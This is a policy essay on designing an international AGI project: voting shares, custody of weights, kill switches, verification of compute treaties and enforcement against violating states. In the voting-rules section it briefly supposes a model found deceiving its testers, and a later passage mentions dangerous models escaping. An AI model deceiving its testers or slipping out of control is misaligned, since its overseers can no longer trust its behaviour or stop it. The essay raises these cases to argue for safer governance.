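Intelsat began in 1964 as an international organisation that owned a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, presents it as a useful addition to models such as CERN, because states used it to jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value. Members invested capital and received satellite service, financial returns and access to the technology.

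Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, initially estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 percent. Its share fell as new members joined, but the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 percent, so it had to persuade some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

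The United States agreed to give up some control later in exchange for a quick start on favourable terms. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped its share at 40 percent, however much it used the satellites. That bargain may be harder to repeat with AI. If the first years of a joint AI project gave the United States a lasting advantage, its partners would have little power to make it renegotiate.

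Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI and ties votes to investment. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10 percent, and other investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with the project's approval and under its oversight. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's and about twice the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025.

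Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. But companies could buy equity without receiving votes. If they bought 23 percent of the equity and only the remaining shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise from 52 percent to 52/77, or 67.5 percent, enough to reach two thirds without any ally. The United States would still need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty text omits that condition. The treaty should state which shares count towards the total.

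### How a voting rule affects a safety decision

Suppose A, B and C hold 45, 25 and 30 percent of the votes. A member has a veto if the other two cannot reach the required share. The last column of the table measures power another way, by counting how often each member brings the total up to the required share across the six orders in which the members could join a proposal.

| Share required | Who can pass a decision | Who has a veto | Times decisive, out of six (A, B, C) |
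|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Any two members | Nobody | 2, 2, 2 |
| Two thirds | A with either B or C | A | 4, 1, 1 |
| Four fifths | All three together | A, B and C | 2, 2, 2 |

Under the two-thirds rule, B and C together have 55 percent and cannot act without A. A and B have 70 percent, and A and C have 75 percent, so neither B nor C can block a decision alone. C's five extra points therefore give it no more power than B. Under a four-fifths rule, even the 75 percent held by A and C is too little, so all three have a veto.

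The effect of a two-thirds rule on safety depends on whether members must vote to stop or to continue. Suppose testers find a model deceiving them, and A wants to continue training while B and C want to stop. If stopping requires two thirds of the vote, training continues, because B and C together have only 55 percent. If continuing requires two thirds, training stops, because A has only 45 percent. A careful treaty would therefore require a large majority to begin each riskier stage, and work would stop by default if the members could not agree.

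A four-fifths vote to continue would be more cautious, but it would let B hold up the project to win a trade dispute. One compromise would let any member with 25 percent pause training for 60 days, but require a second member's support to extend the pause.

Voting rules also affect accountability. Under the two-thirds rule, no decision can pass without A's support, so A's citizens know that their government shares responsibility for every decision that does. Under the four-fifths rule, all three governments share that responsibility, but each can blame the others when a proposal fails. The project should publish how each government voted and why, after a delay if the details are dangerous.

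### Who holds the computers, the weights and the switch

The MAGIC proposal suggests a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. A small host would find it harder to dominate the project, but also harder to protect the site against a powerful state. The Intelsat plan would put half of the computing power in the United States and half in eight other founding countries. If those eight had equal amounts, each would have about 6 percent. If the United States seized the facilities on its soil, it would have far more computing power than any partner, so the plan lacks the balance of facilities that Oppenheimer's group wanted.

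The plan would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, at least two thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. With nine founders, any six could unlock the weights and any four could block this. A thief who broke into one country's store would get nothing usable. The protection is weaker while the model is running because the chips need decrypted weights, and whoever controls the building may find a way to copy them. Forethought proposes the arrangement only if it is technically feasible.

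Kill switches, which shut down the data centres remotely, are meant to discourage a host from taking over, though they cannot recall weights that someone has already copied. Leaders of every founding country would have access to the switches. If each of the nine could stop the work alone, and each had a 5 percent chance a year of doing so for an unrelated reason, the chance of at least one such shutdown in a given year would be 37 percent (1 − 0.95⁹). The treaty could limit the damage by having the switch stop training but leave existing services running, so that a quarrel between governments did not cut off hospitals.

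The three designs also differ in who may use the results. A laboratory like CERN would publish them. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. Under the Intelsat plan, members would share the profits, and other countries that followed the rules could buy restricted access. Any of these treaties should specify whether a member's army or police may use the models, because a government might otherwise join mainly for that purpose.

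### Caution against concentrated power

Supporters of a single project argue that it would end the race between AI developers. A company that stops for three months to investigate a fault may lose its lead, but a sole developer would only be delayed. *Taking control* (2023) adds that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of highly dangerous systems and let researchers study how to control them without competitive pressure.

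A joint project works only if every state capable of competing takes part. A coalition without China would replace a race between companies with a race between blocs. Under the Intelsat plan, China would be invited to join, though not as a founder, and MacAskill concedes that such a project is less likely to include China than a UN-led one. The plan would also fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts getting AGI sooner in exchange for more control over when to slow down. China might reasonably conclude that a 52 percent American project with record training runs would speed up the race.

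Critics also worry that a successful project could hold too much power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that progress could be so fast, sustained and concentrated that the leading project becomes far more powerful than the rest of the world. Its voting rules would then matter as much as a constitution, although few citizens would have had a say in them. MacAskill replies that a purely American project would concentrate power even more, since no partner could restrain it. But he admits that an international project concentrates power more than well-regulated private development, and lists this among his main hesitations.

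Several companies could keep developing AGI under a model based on wide shareholding. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes leaving development to one or more companies, encouraging people around the world to buy their shares, and strengthening corporate governance within government rules. Bostrom thinks this is more practical than a project modeled on CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is near. The model would spread profits more widely than control, since small shareholders rarely have much influence over a company. Competing companies could also still race to build AGI.

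Rival developers can also expose each other's errors. If each of three independent teams has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 percent (0.3³). But three rival developers would build three dangerous models, each of which could escape or be stolen. A single project could keep some of the benefit by paying separate teams to attack the same model and protecting those teams from the project's managers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks. Such teams are useful but less independent than a rival developer, because the project still pays them.

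The project should publish its safety research by default so that outsiders can check its reasoning. But Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason for exceptions, which is that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller, more controllable model might also make the largest models much more powerful. An independent panel could decide what to withhold and review each decision after a year or two, so that managers could not use secrecy to hide their mistakes.

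A single project is also a target for theft. Baruch wanted to spread dangerous nuclear plants around the world, and warned that a state which seized one might build a bomb within 12 months. By contrast, someone who stole a finished AI model could use it as soon as they had enough chips to run it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* advises preparing detailed plans for responding to stolen weights or an internal power grab. Splitting the weights helps against an outside thief, but does less against a majority of governments that agree to misuse the model.

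### What each design does to the six values

The CERN model protects openness best. Its researchers could publish, rivals could keep working, and a state that disliked the project could stay out. The model would also leave sovereignty and privacy largely unchanged. It would improve security only modestly, because it would do nothing to stop a dangerous training run in another country. Poorer states would benefit from published research but might have little influence over what the laboratory studied. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests keeping research open at one level of access and protecting sensitive work at another. This would preserve much of the openness if a body outside the laboratory decided which work was sensitive.

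MAGIC gives up openness for security. Its scientists would accept monitoring of their private lives, risk prison for revealing secrets and promise not to do similar work after leaving. Researchers elsewhere could not legally train a competing model, so a scientist who disagreed with the project's methods could not test a large-scale alternative elsewhere. Cloud companies would also have to watch for large training runs, although Hausenloy and colleagues say the companies already track the size of these runs for business reasons. The security gain could be large if nearly every state joined and the laboratory stopped when it could not prove a model safe. Accountability would depend on a few vetted people being able to tell governments the truth about work that nobody else could see.

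The Intelsat design is the easiest for the United States to accept and the least equal. Small founders would gain some power over major decisions, while most of the world would receive money and access without a vote. Half of the 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing would be divided equally, giving each of 190 countries about 0.026 percent of the project. If the project became worth $10 trillion, this share alone would be worth about $2.6 billion to a country such as Fiji. That would be a large sum for Fiji, but it would not let the government delay the release of a model it considered dangerous.

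## Checking that states comply

Even a single joint project would need to know that nobody outside it was training a rival model. Every other agreement that limits AI needs verification too, meaning the checks by which parties find out whether others keep their obligations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that:

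- developers really did the work they declared
- the declared work obeys the rules
- known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work
- nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

A careful state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres. The state would then build a hidden data centre, and improving the checks on declarations would achieve little.

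Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle cover all four tasks alone, so using several gives inspectors a backup if one fails. The table uses their names for the layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The AI chip keeps a signed record of what it ran. | Attackers have often broken such features. | Limited versions exist but are probably not secure enough. |
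| Off-chip network tap | A separate device samples the data that chips exchange. | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware. | Designs exist, but technical problems remain. |
| Off-chip analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signals. | The measurements are imprecise. | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through a protected channel. | A small, loyal team may stay silent. | Usable now |
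| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff. | Some people lie well. | Usable now |
| National intelligence activities | States use satellites, intercepted messages and spies. | Other states cannot easily check the evidence. | In use, with uncertain results |

These methods are meant for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. At the rate assumed in earlier examples, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, sixteen times the threshold at which MIRI's draft bans training. All six layers could therefore work as intended and still miss a smaller run that the draft forbids.

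### Declaring and counting the chips

Verification starts with each state declaring its AI chips, who owns them and where they are. Inspectors later compare what they find with these declarations. Governments could require companies to report this information now, but undeclared chips cannot be detected from the declarations alone.

Public records of AI chips have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located only 15 percent, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a more thorough search would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

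Sales documents fill some of these gaps. But Nvidia's chips often pass through a server builder, a distributor and a small reseller before they reach a customer, and any of them can forge a document. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore rates the effectiveness of document checks as low. The paper covers American export controls, but most of its methods would also suit a treaty.

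Inspectors can then visit the declared sites, read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for MIRI, says such visits could begin immediately if states allowed them. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective but expensive.

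A criminal case from 2026 shows how a site's operators could fool inspectors. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummies with the right labels and serial numbers in place of the missing servers. During an inspection, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on as well as read their labels, and check the identity of anyone showing them around.

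Video inspection costs less than a visit, but software can now generate convincing live video of an orderly data centre. An inspector can make faking harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in particular chips, chosen at random, within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that arrives on time was probably still in the country. Nobody has used this method for export controls yet, but it should barely disrupt a data centre, since staff already replace faulty chips.

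A chip can also help prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the message may have taken an indirect route.

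Researchers have built a basic location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for newer chips. An American bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The method cannot detect chips in a warehouse or in transit, and a thief who extracted a chip's key could use it to answer the check from somewhere else. China would also have little reason to trust servers that an American company controls, so a treaty would need servers that both sides can inspect.

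### Observing what the chips do

Chips may be used for forbidden work even when they are where they should be. The most direct evidence of how they are used would come from the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could record every job and digitally sign the record.

Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips are secure enough to use for checking compliance. In 2020 a graduate student using a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Designers also tend to put speed before security, and they can rarely repair a flaw in the hardware after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

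Separate devices avoid some of these problems because states can add them to existing chips and design them for security alone. A network tap samples the data that moves between chips, and inspectors check whether the sample matches the declared work. Inspectors can read it only if the data is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. To see all the traffic inside a cluster, engineers would have to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips.

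Power meters reveal less information. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for this rhythm in a whole site's power supply, at between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second, to test whether a meter could detect that an operator had secretly replaced customers' work with a training run. Power-delivery equipment can suppress these frequencies, and the operator can try to disguise the load.

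A sensor closer to the chip should pick up a clearer signal. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares declared work with the electric current that an Nvidia H200 draws, using recordings in which training is hidden inside ordinary customer work. A laboratory test on one type of chip falls far short of a working inspection system. To keep the margin of error small, a treaty might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

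Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to customers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Engineers could probably build this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

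A group of 128 H100s would need about 300 years to repeat the largest training runs of 2025, but less than eight months to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Isolating such groups would therefore work much better for a treaty that stops only frontier training than for MIRI's draft. Isolation will also become less effective as developers learn to train models over slower connections.

### Re-running samples of the declared work

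Inspectors can test a declaration by repeating part of the training it describes. During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records the data and code used in between. Inspectors choose one interval at random, start from the earlier copy, run the same steps on their own chips and compare the result with the later copy. If the two differ by more than small rounding errors, the declaration is probably false.

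A developer might still invent a record of work it never did that passes the test, and researchers have not found a complete defence. Re-running work also cannot reveal jobs the developer left out, so inspectors have to add up the chips' time as well. Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days provide 300,000 chip-days. If verified jobs account for 95 percent of that time, the other 15,000 chip-days are enough for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Two such months would be enough to exceed MIRI's limit, so a treaty with a low limit needs very accurate accounts.

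Inspectors also have to run the developer's most valuable secrets on computers that neither side can misuse. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on small "trusted clusters" of chips, which the inspectors supply and guard so that the developer cannot fake the results. The developer guards the room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so the inspectors cannot take its model with them.

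Even a perfect record of what a developer did would not settle whether the model is safe, because safety tests remain unreliable.

### Listening to staff

People working on a forbidden project can reveal violations that no meter records. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. Suppose, for illustration, that each person on a forbidden project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A project with 287 people would then have a 94 percent chance of being exposed, while a project with 20 people would have an 18 percent chance.

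Such projects could soon need far fewer people, because AI companies are automating their own research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI systems will do much of this work by the time an agreement takes effect. The remaining staff, including those who maintain the data centres, might not know what the chips were being used for.

Staff who report violations matter most if a treaty restricts research, as MIRI's proposed treaty does. About half of the improvements in training methods behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. Nobody knows how to find every group of chips that small, so a researcher's colleague may be the only person who can reveal a forbidden experiment.

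Employees can report violations on their own initiative or answer inspectors' questions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It could also place permanent inspectors in the largest AI laboratories, as the United States has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

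*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests funding better lie detectors and using them on researchers and officials. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs on their staff, but scientists have not established that these are reliable. Baker and colleagues refuse to recommend lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Their caution seems right, since every government that had a working lie detector would keep it, including those that imprison their critics.

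### Comparing the results with national intelligence

States can search for hidden sites without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a shipping container.

In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program examined satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They could not rule out that a site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go undetected if a state concealed it. Electricity records help, but cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters and paper mills also use a lot of power day and night.

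*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by how much access they need. Those that need the least, such as satellites and other intelligence, would still be available if a state expelled the inspectors. The nuclear treaties from SALT I (1972) to New START barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring, and a treaty on AI should include the same rule.

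Intelligence is most useful for deciding where inspectors should look. Agencies rarely reveal their sources, so other states may have to take an accusation on trust, and accusations can be wrong, as American and British claims about banned weapons in Iraq were before the 2003 war. States without large intelligence services would also depend on the United States or China to tell them about violations. That is unfair to them and gives those two governments influence over whom the others suspect. Inspectors who visit suspected sites and publish their findings would reduce this dependence.

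### If an agreement came before the tools

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. One exception was a secure processor that sits beside an existing AI chip and checks its work. They thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues still say that methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They want the United States and China to develop tools that both can trust.

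Demand for these tools is growing. A July 2026 letter signed by 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta urged Washington to back international work on the tools, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the laboratories want neutral guidance that can confirm they have all slowed down. Amodo, which supplies hardware for such research, argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that the tools could let the US and China control the pace of AI without naively trusting each other.

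Governments could start without the new tools if they accepted more intrusion or more lost work. Where no trustworthy sensor exists, inspectors can stay inside a data centre and, as in MIRI's draft, have unexplained chips switched off. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026) points out that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres, and that better tools would let them reopen. An inspector can check that a machine is off without these tools, so they mainly protect the benefits of AI.

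AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors could detect an unapproved training run by questioning staff and examining equipment, much as an air-traffic controller would notice an aircraft trying to take off without permission. The comparison fits a large site that inspectors already know about, but not a hidden one.

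### Which nuclear tools transfer

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge whether a state keeps its nuclear promises. It assesses how hard each would be to build for AI, whether it would need several states to cooperate, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could start.

| IAEA tool | Possible version for AI | Krawec's rating |
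|---|---|---|
| A database of public information, such as news, scientific papers and social media posts | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state must declare | Developers publish more about their computing power, incidents and safety tests | Medium, because companies would have to agree |
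| A complete list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low, because it needs an agency that can demand the list |

The ratings measure how easily someone could start using a tool, not how much it would reveal. A public database is easy to build, but people running a secret project will try to leave no trace in it. The hardware list has the lowest rating, although most of the later checks depend on it. A treaty could create the agency needed for the list, but that may take a long time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps.

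The IAEA's tools for comparing information transfer best to AI. An AI agency could check states' declarations against inspectors' findings and public information, as the IAEA does. Many of the IAEA's other tools measure nuclear material, which has no close equivalent in software.

A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90 left. If inspectors find 85, five kilograms are missing. The same accounting works for chips but not for a trained model, because the accounts still balance after someone has stolen a copy.

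Software also lacks an agreed test of danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm against objective standards. Researchers can examine the inside of an AI model, but doing so does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors from two countries could therefore study the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it breaks the rules.

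### How much several checks add

Several weak checks can together catch most violations. For example, if six checks each catch a violation 30 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, each misses it 70 percent of the time. All six then miss it about 12 percent of the time (0.7⁶), so at least one catches it about 88 percent of the time.

But failures are often related. If all six checks start from the same list of declared data centres, they all miss any undeclared site. Suppose that 40 percent of violations happen at undeclared sites. If each check catches half of the rest, it still catches 30 percent of all violations (0.6 × 0.5). But all six together now catch only 59 percent (0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁶)), and adding a hundred more such checks could not raise this above 60 percent.

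Negotiators should ask what could defeat several checks at once. Two sensors from the same factory could share a hidden flaw, but a sensor and a whistleblower probably wouldn't fail for the same reason. Potential whistleblowers can also strengthen the technical checks, because a state would need engineers to tamper with thousands of sensors, and one of those engineers might talk.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

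Most alarms may be false even when inspectors are good at their work. Suppose, again for illustration, that 2 of 1,000 data centres cheat, and that inspectors catch 90 percent of cheats but wrongly flag 2 percent of honest sites. On average, they will flag 1.8 cheats and about 20 honest sites, so about 1 alarm in 12 is real. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a second check with the same error rates, if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

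| | All sites | Flagged by the first check | Flagged by both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Honest | 998 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Share that is cheating | 0.2% | 8% | 80% |

A first alarm should therefore lead to questions rather than punishment, and the second check should use a different method. If unusual cooling equipment caused a false alarm from a power meter, the same meter will give the same false alarm again. An interview or a re-run of the declared work would be more informative.

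Some cheats pass the second check, which lowers the chance of catching one from 90 to 81 percent in this example. Inspectors should therefore keep watching a site that passes the second check instead of clearing it completely.

An alarm is also more likely to be real where cheating is more common. If 100 of the 1,000 sites cheated, 90 of 108 alarms would be real. Inspectors can therefore start with sites already under suspicion because of intelligence or a whistleblower's report. But they should also visit some sites at random, so that a government cannot aim every inspection at its commercial rivals.

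Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, use a more intrusive check on part of it, and then demand a temporary pause or a limited penalty. Each step needs a short deadline, since a site with 10,000 H100s could break MIRI's limit in three days. The operator should have to preserve its records as soon as an alarm is raised, and inspectors should keep the operator's name confidential until a second check confirms the problem. States should use stronger enforcement measures only after a breach is proven.

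### What inspection exposes

Inspection makes governments and companies answerable to people they do not control. But the information that best proves compliance is often what these governments and companies most want to protect. In the system Baker and colleagues describe, a developer would declare its model weights, training code, training data and records of use. A rival that obtained the weights would have the model, and an intelligence agency that obtained the records could learn what millions of people had asked the model.

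One remedy is to build devices that can report very little. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all traffic in and out of a data centre but gives inspectors only hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, but any change to the data produces a different hash. If inspectors later ask to examine a job, the company must produce data that matches the hash, so it cannot substitute a false record that looks more innocent.

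By itself, this device makes it harder to smuggle out the results of forbidden work but does not directly stop the work. It also creates a privacy problem, because a company can only produce matching data if it has kept the data, which may include private conversations it would otherwise have deleted. A treaty should limit how much data the company keeps and for how long, and forbid the police to use it.

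Inspectors could also receive only a "yes" or "no" from each test. This protects a company's model well, because each answer reveals at most one bit of information and a 1,000-gigabyte model contains eight trillion. It protects individuals much less, because a government could learn from a single answer whether a certain journalist had used the service. The parties should therefore agree in advance on the permitted kinds of test, and someone who represents users should be able to see which tests the inspectors ran. But inspectors may have to keep some tests secret from developers, who could otherwise prepare a model to pass them.

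Another remedy is equipment that both sides can examine. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, published designs that are the same for everyone. The host could take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden transmitters, while the inspectors could use seals that show whether anyone has opened the rest. This works better for a power meter than for an advanced chip, which has too many parts for anyone to check completely. Both sides also learn how the device works by examining it, and either might exploit a flaw it finds instead of reporting it.

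Whistleblowers can reveal a violation without opening a whole company to foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues would let them report only on agreed subjects and only to the inspectors. Inspectors would also meet employees regularly and in person. If they met everyone, a manager could not identify the informant by who had asked for a meeting.

No treaty can fully protect someone who reports a secret project in a police state. Asylum helps only those who can leave, and the colleagues they leave behind may face interrogation. A reward may also tempt people to invent a violation, so inspectors should confirm a report before paying for it or acting on it. Even in a state that complies, a foreign agency could pose as the inspectors and ask engineers for military secrets.

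Military work is the hardest to inspect. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to check many agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices. For large data centres, a state could let inspectors confirm the number of chips and the size of each computing job without learning the job's purpose. This might be enough to check a limit on training, but not a ban on particular military uses.

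Some equipment could also give the inspectors too much power. Engineers might one day design chips that stop working without regular approval, so that a hidden data centre would soon become useless. Whoever controlled the approvals could switch off another country's hospitals and banks as well as its forbidden training runs. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses such a control. A more cautious design would let inspectors see each approval but not refuse it. The host state would keep control of its computers, and the inspectors would still learn where the chips were running.

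## Enforcing the agreement across states

Inspectors can show that a state has broken an AI treaty, but they cannot make it stop. Other governments have to punish the state or take away what it gained. A government that expects neither has little reason to comply.

### What it takes to deter a state

A penalty deters cheating only if its size, multiplied by the chance that the cheater is caught and punished, exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose a state would gain 100 from a forbidden training run. A penalty of 60 would fail even if detection were certain. If inspectors would detect the run only half the time, the penalty must exceed 200. If other governments would then impose it in only half of the detected cases, it must exceed 400.

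These figures apply only if the cheater keeps its gain even when it is caught. If other states stop the project whenever they detect it, the cheater gets its 100 only when it escapes detection, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the cheater keeps its gain | Penalty needed if others stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 400 | 300 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
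| 80% | 125 | 25 |
| 90% | 111 | 11 |

A treaty that can halt a project therefore needs much milder punishments, provided that the halt comes before training ends.

A decisive lead in AI could make the gain from breaking the agreement enormous. A model that can do AI research could help its owner build a better one, so a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could catch up. The owner might also become strong enough to ignore sanctions or defeat an attack. If a government expects to reach that point within four months, a penalty that takes effect after six will not deter it.

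The gain also depends on how dangerous the government thinks its own project is. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because it could destroy the state that builds it. Suppose the government in the example sees a 30 percent chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 200. Its expected gain falls from 100 to 10 (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200). If the chance of detection is one half, a penalty above 20 is then enough to deter it. Evidence of danger that both rivals accept may improve compliance more than any sanction, but it will not restrain a leader who is sure that his own engineers are careful enough to avoid disaster.

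### When the violator can block the penalty

The UN Security Council can require every UN member to impose sanctions and can authorise force. But any of its five permanent members can veto either step to protect itself or an ally.

The best way so far to keep a veto from blocking penalties is to make them start automatically unless the Security Council votes to prevent them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked this way. If a participant reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, and a voting rule cannot make a great power carry out sanctions.

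MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the United States and China a veto like the one in the UN Security Council, although it does not depend on that body. They are the first members of its Executive Council, which must reach consensus before a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The council also decides whether a party has broken the agreement, and can then order closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. The United States could block any of these measures against an American laboratory, a power Canada would not have if the laboratory were Canadian.

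A treaty could deny the accused state a vote. The World Trade Organization goes further, since its members adopt a ruling on a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, oppose it. But the United States refused to approve new judges for the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing government can now block a ruling by appealing it. An AI treaty should keep judges in office until their successors take over.

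Even with a ruling in their favor, weaker states may be unable to punish a powerful one. In 2007, WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua and Barbuda to withhold $21 million a year in trade concessions from the United States over its restrictions on online gambling. The sum was trivial to the American economy, and the United States kept the restrictions.

For the United States and China, the most credible penalty is probably reciprocity, where if one exceeds the limit, the other may too. Neither would need anyone's permission to use it or have to give up trade. But it would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop. A milder version would let the injured party do one training run as large as the illegal one, after which both would return to the limit. This would remove the cheater's advantage but create a second dangerous model.

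The response also has to be quick. MIRI's draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A large site could break the draft's training limit before that explanation is due, so a well-founded complaint should pause the suspected run while the state prepares its answer.

### Four instruments compared

| Instrument | What it does to a forbidden project | Speed | Main weakness |
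|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and trade limits | Raises its cost but leaves it running | Months or years | A determined government accepts the cost. |
| Denial of chips | Limits its growth | Years, if the state has a large stock | Chips already in the country keep working. |
| Joint shutdown | Stops the chips it uses | Hours to weeks | Rivals do not yet have a design they both trust. |
| Force | Destroys its hardware | Hours, once a government decides | It may start a war. |

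Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, but North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite them. A government that expects a decisive advantage from AI may behave more like North Korea, and sanctions will do much of their harm to ordinary people. Trade limits can be more targeted. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that members ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. This would hurt the companies that profit from their country staying outside more than it would hurt the general public.

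Denying chips works slowly against a state that already has many, and is much more effective against one that has few. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100s when its suppliers cut it off, and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. After five years it would still have about 59,000. Those chips could exceed MIRI's limit in half a day and repeat the largest training runs of 2025 in about eight months.

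Hardware that the parties can switch off together would act faster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added security processor that could enforce a treaty in two ways. The processor could apply the same fixed rules to every owner, for example by refusing any training run above a limit. Or it could require an operating licence that the parties renew regularly, so they could stop a violator's chips by withholding renewal.

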